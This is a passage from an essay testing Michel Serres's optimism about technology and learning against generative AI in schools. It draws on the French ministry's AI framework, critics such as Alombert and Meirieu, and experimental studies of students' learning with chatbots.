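The education ministry has had to deal with more immediate matters. On 7 February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris, the education minister Élisabeth Borne promised a framework for the use of AI in schools, which the ministry published that June. Télérama's *Chacun cherche son IA* (2025), a magazine report on teachers trying out AI in the Créteil area and elsewhere, describes several of its rules. The ministry recommends that pupils use AI on their own only from *quatrième*, the class for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds.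 It also asks schools to protect pupils' data and consider the tools' environmental impact.

The age limit marks a practical difference from *Petite Poucette*. Serres began the 2011 speech by asking who turns up at school, at college and at university, and he seemed to offer one portrait for all of them. Near the end, he said he would like to be eighteen, "the age of Petite Poucette and Petit Poucet". A ministry has to decide what an eleven-year-old may do alone, and a portrait of an eighteen-year-old is little help with that decision.

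The rule on cheating comes closest to Serres's subject. According to Télérama, the ministry treats using AI for schoolwork as fraud if it is done "sans autorisation explicite et sans travail personnel d'appropriation" (without explicit permission and without personal work to make the result one's own). Read strictly, the "and" would spare a pupil who had no permission but reworked the answer thoroughly, and also one who had permission and changed nothing. *Appropriation* is a fair word for what Serres called assimilating knowledge. He told teachers not to doubt that pupils could do this, and the ministry now asks pupils to show that they have done it.

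## Whether the argument holds for generative AI

Serres is optimistic about the computer because he thinks writing and printing took over mental work that people used to do themselves and freed their minds for higher work, and he expects the computer to do the same. Extending this argument to ChatGPT means assuming that pupils will again hand over less valuable work than they keep, and that they will put the effort they save into something better. Both assumptions hold fairly well for Montaigne's bookshelves, but both may fail for a chatbot.

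### One essay, three aids

Suppose a fifteen-year-old has to write two pages on why the French Revolution broke out. With a book at hand, she doesn't need to know the facts by heart, but she still has to decide whether the price of bread mattered more than the king's debts, order her reasons, write the sentences and notice when two of them contradict each other. A search engine also spares her from remembering where to look, which Serres counted as a further benefit. By ranking its results, it does part of the selecting for her too, which he did not discuss. With a chatbot, she can type in the teacher's question unchanged and get back a plan, an argument and two pages of finished prose.

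| Operation | Book | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Leaves the pupil | Leaves, along with the need to know where to look | Leaves |
| Selection | Stays | Leaves in part, through the ranking | Can leave |
| Planning | Stays | Stays | Can leave |
| Wording | Stays | Stays, unless she copies | Can leave |
| Checking | Stays | Stays | Stays only if she insists on it |

Unlike a book, a chatbot can plan a pupil's essay, but how much of the work it does depends on what she asks for. She may write the whole essay herself and ask only what the Estates General were. Checking its answers is especially difficult, because she needs to remember some history to notice a wrong date, and recall was the first task she handed over.

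Oudeyer (2024), in *IA générative, société et éducation*, reports a pilot survey that his team at the research institute Inria carried out in Nouvelle-Aquitaine in June 2024. More than 90 per cent of pupils in *seconde*, the first year of the lycée, had already used generative AI to help with homework. Many of those who had tried ChatGPT now used it instead of a search engine to find information. He also cites a national poll of users in general, not pupils specifically, in which 44 per cent said they reused the output without changing it.

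### What was supposed to stay on the shoulders

The main objection to Serres is that most of the thinking a pupil does for an essay is planning and wording it. By his account, only intuition and the joy of invention stay on Petite Poucette's shoulders. He did not say whether composition stays there too, but for most pupils, finding a line of argument and the words for it is the closest schoolwork comes to invention.

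If finding a new proof counts as invention, then invention can leave the head too. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One disproves a conjecture about how many edges a path must follow between two corners of a many-sided, high-dimensional solid. The other is a method for solving linear programmes in which the number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the length of the numbers involved. Serres had said in 2018 that software already solved problems beyond us, but he did not conclude that it could invent.

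A defender could answer that mathematicians had posed both problems decades earlier, and that seeing which questions are worth asking is also a kind of invention. That is fair, but it leaves people much less to invent than Serres promised, and pupils usually get their questions from the teacher. The mathematics also matters less for schools than it may seem, because schools don't expect a fifteen-year-old to disprove the Hirsch conjecture. She writes an essay that thousands of pupils have written before her so that she can learn to write the next one, and she would need that practice even if no machine could invent anything.

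### The reply from Plato

Serres's defenders can reply better with his own rule that mental functions change with the medium that supports them. On this view, teachers miss a kind of reasoning that went with paper, and pupils with chatbots will develop another kind, perhaps by questioning a machine or judging between drafts. People have also had this fear before. Thamus warned that writing would bring forgetfulness and false wisdom, and we know of his warning only because Plato wrote it down.

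The precedent supports Serres less than it seems to. By his own account, Thamus was right about memory, since people with books did stop learning Thucydides by heart, and the disagreement is about whether the loss was worth it. The rule about functions is also too easy to defend, because someone can say that whatever pupils have lost belonged to the old support. A convincing reply has to name the new function and show that pupils have it.

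Plato also complained that a written text repeats the same thing to every reader, whether or not it suits them. Meirieu includes this point in the passage on his slides. A chatbot repairs this defect, since it answers follow-up questions and can explain the Estates General differently to a child and to a student. But it also makes the false wisdom worse, because it can write a pupil's homework, which a scroll could not do. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the pupil asks for an explanation or an essay.

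### Critics who accept the premise

Sebastian Olma, who reviewed *Petite Poucette* for the Institute of Network Cultures in 2014, accuses Serres of a "mixture of euphoria for and ignorance of current technological developments". He says schools should cultivate critical, analytical abilities instead of expecting "digital natives" to manage by themselves. Olma accepts that the young may be holding their heads in their hands, but says good education would help them put those heads back on their shoulders.

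Olma makes the case with the same Zola novel that Serres used. Serres admired the shopkeeper's labyrinth, but Olma prefers Denise Baudu, a young woman from the country who sells clothes in the shop. She understands the new commerce better than most people around her and takes an interest in it without being seduced by it. She is a good model for a pupil with a chatbot, although Zola has her learn the trade at a draper's in Valognes before she sees the great store. Olma was writing eight years before ChatGPT and offers no evidence about what pupils can or cannot do, so his review criticizes Serres's attitude more than it tests Serres's claim.

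Writers who are not among the enthusiasts also make the comparison with printing. Julien Gautier and Guillaume Vergne, two philosophy teachers, founded the online education review Skhole in 2008. In the foreword to their book on schools and digital technology, which the Académie de Bordeaux (2019) summarises, they call the digital revolution a cultural and social change as large as the one printing brought. The book grew out of a 2010 interview with Meirieu, the philosopher Denis Kambouchner and Bernard Stiegler, a philosopher of technology.

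Stiegler's influence is strong in the work of Anne Alombert, a philosopher and former member of France's national digital council. She set out her view of generative AI in *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Verdier and Lemoine that does not mention Serres. She starts, as Serres might have, from the claim that intelligence has always been artificial, from cut flints to ChatGPT, because people think with the objects around them. She also says, crediting the reading researcher Maryanne Wolf, that moving from print to screens changes how neurons connect. But where Serres saw a new kind of head, she concludes that some areas of the brain may fall out of use and become hard to reactivate.

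For Alombert, the automation of expression itself is new. Someone using a typewriter still had to interpret and mean something, but one AI system can now write the prompt for another, and so on, without anyone interpreting anything. People who keep delegating their expression become dependent on the service and build up what she calls a "dette cognitive" (cognitive debt). But when Henri Verdier remarks that many French students load their course notes into a chatbot and have it coach them for exams, she says teachers should encourage them.

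Her most useful point is that people should count on their fingers and write out multiplications before they use a calculator, and learn to write with a pencil, apply syntax and form arguments before they write prompts. Serres does not set this condition in his history, but his main example, Montaigne, meets it. Montaigne could forget his authors because he had read them, and he had spoken Latin since early childhood. A pupil who has never put an argument together is in a different position from an adult who has stopped doing so.

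Serres's love of the labyrinth can be used to criticise chatbots. In *Habiter le tiers sociotechnique*, Ouardi (2026) argues that these models are dangerous less because they make mistakes than because they remove the detours, slowness and dead ends through which people learn. She wants to preserve the possibility of getting lost. Serres wanted universities to be confusing for much the same reason, and a tool that goes straight from the question to a finished answer leaves people little to discover by accident.

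Philippe Meirieu's objection would hold even if chatbots taught perfectly. In *Avec l’intelligence artificielle, c’est le modèle politique de notre école*, he describes a plan that he attributes to enthusiasts for teaching machines in France and the United States. Software would handle instruction, while youth workers would handle socialisation through sport, crafts and the arts. He rejects this split because he thinks pupils who learn alone with software do not acquire the same knowledge as pupils who have to explain, object and adjust to one another in class. He sees this shared knowledge, which he calls "le commun", as the purpose of school, and he traces the idea to Condorcet and Ferdinand Buisson, a founder of the republican school.

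Meirieu does not name Serres in the article, but he answers the question Serres asked the academicians in 2011 about why they had all come to one room. Meirieu gives no evidence that knowledge learned with others is different, and in plenty of ordinary lessons pupils do little explaining or objecting. His claim is mainly political, and test scores could not settle it.

### What pupils can do when the tool is gone

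Experiments can test whether using AI weakens or strengthens a pupil's own abilities, provided they distinguish succeeding at a task from learning what it was meant to teach. *Les compétences info-documentaires à l'ère des intelligences artificielles génératives* (2026), from ÉduNum, a French periodical for school librarians, makes this distinction through an interview with the psychologist André Tricot. A good essay written with ChatGPT is evidence that a pupil succeeded at the task, but finding out what the pupil learned requires a test without ChatGPT.

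Alombert's "dette cognitive" comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an MIT Media Lab study by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025). Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third of them used an AI chatbot, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The chatbot group showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from what they had just written. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions. Those who now wrote without the chatbot showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands, which is the main evidence that a debt had built up.

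The MIT study is small for the conclusions drawn from it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the design needed about 159 participants. They also found that the MIT team reports the fourth session's quoting results in opposite ways in two chapters. The measure of "significant connections" only compares groups, so a lower number in one group does not prove that its members' brains were less active. Alombert herself concedes that the study may not be representative.

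ENAC (2026), the French civil aviation school, makes a different criticism. The researchers told the ChatGPT group to write with the tool but gave them no learning goal, so they set up the delegation to ChatGPT whose effects they then measured. This limits what the study can show about well-designed teaching, but it matters less for concerns about homework, since pupils working alone at home seldom have a learning goal either.

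Stanković and colleagues point out a detail of the study that is relevant to Serres: people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those who used no tools. The table above would lead us to expect this, because people who search still write their own sentences. But with 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The evidence from school mathematics is stronger. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with roughly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give them answers, and others practised alone. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, the chatbot group solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than those who practised alone, but scored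 17 per cent lower on a later test without the chatbot. A third group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers. They solved 127 per cent more practice problems than students who practised alone, but did no better on the test.

The hints prevented the harm but did not produce a gain. The first group's result is awkward for Serres, because these students handed their reasoning over to the model and then did worse at the same kind of problem. The experiment covered one subject and used a model that is now old, but a newer model that solves more problems correctly would, if anything, make copying the answer more tempting.

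Other trials have had results more favourable to AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), a report on a campus tutoring system, describes a randomised trial in university physics where a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes. The best evidence for ordinary chatbots comes from Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students in half the rooms could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without AI, and returned about a week later to take another test and write another essay, also without AI.

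Students with access to ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students with access had also spent slightly less time writing and slightly more time reading and searching, the sort of shift Serres hoped for. Cheating may explain some of the first result, because students in the ChatGPT rooms broke the rules of that test more often, but nobody broke them in the second session.

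The lasting benefits seem to have depended on what students asked ChatGPT to do. Those who had it explain things kept most of their lead after a week. Those who had it do the writing submitted much better essays on the day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had access. The students who had it write for them were only 9 per cent of the AI users, probably six or seven people, and they had chosen to work that way, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards explanations, and in four of them these learners did better on later tests than learners who used the same tool without guidance.

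The Middlebury result may also depend on the time limit. Students had up to 35 minutes and most used all of it, so effort saved on writing could go into reading. At home a pupil can finish early and do something else. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. They estimated that students who took up AI got higher homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams. According to Contractor and Reyes, the loss was mainly among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as their classmates performed just as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), based on millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, also links generative AI to less study time and less lasting knowledge. Neither study assigned AI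 at random, so other differences between pupils may explain part of the effect. But both cast doubt on the assumption that people will use the time they save for higher-level work.

A defender of Serres could object that an exam without the machine tests the functions of the old medium, like judging Montaigne on what he could recite. The objection has some force for facts but less for mathematical reasoning, which a pupil needs in order to notice the machine's mistakes. These experiments also barely test Serres's prediction of more invention. The closest measure again comes from Contractor and Reyes, who found that essays by students with ChatGPT were practically as similar to one another as those by the other group. They contrast this with earlier experiments on AI-assisted writing and brainstorming, in which participants' ideas became less varied as a group.
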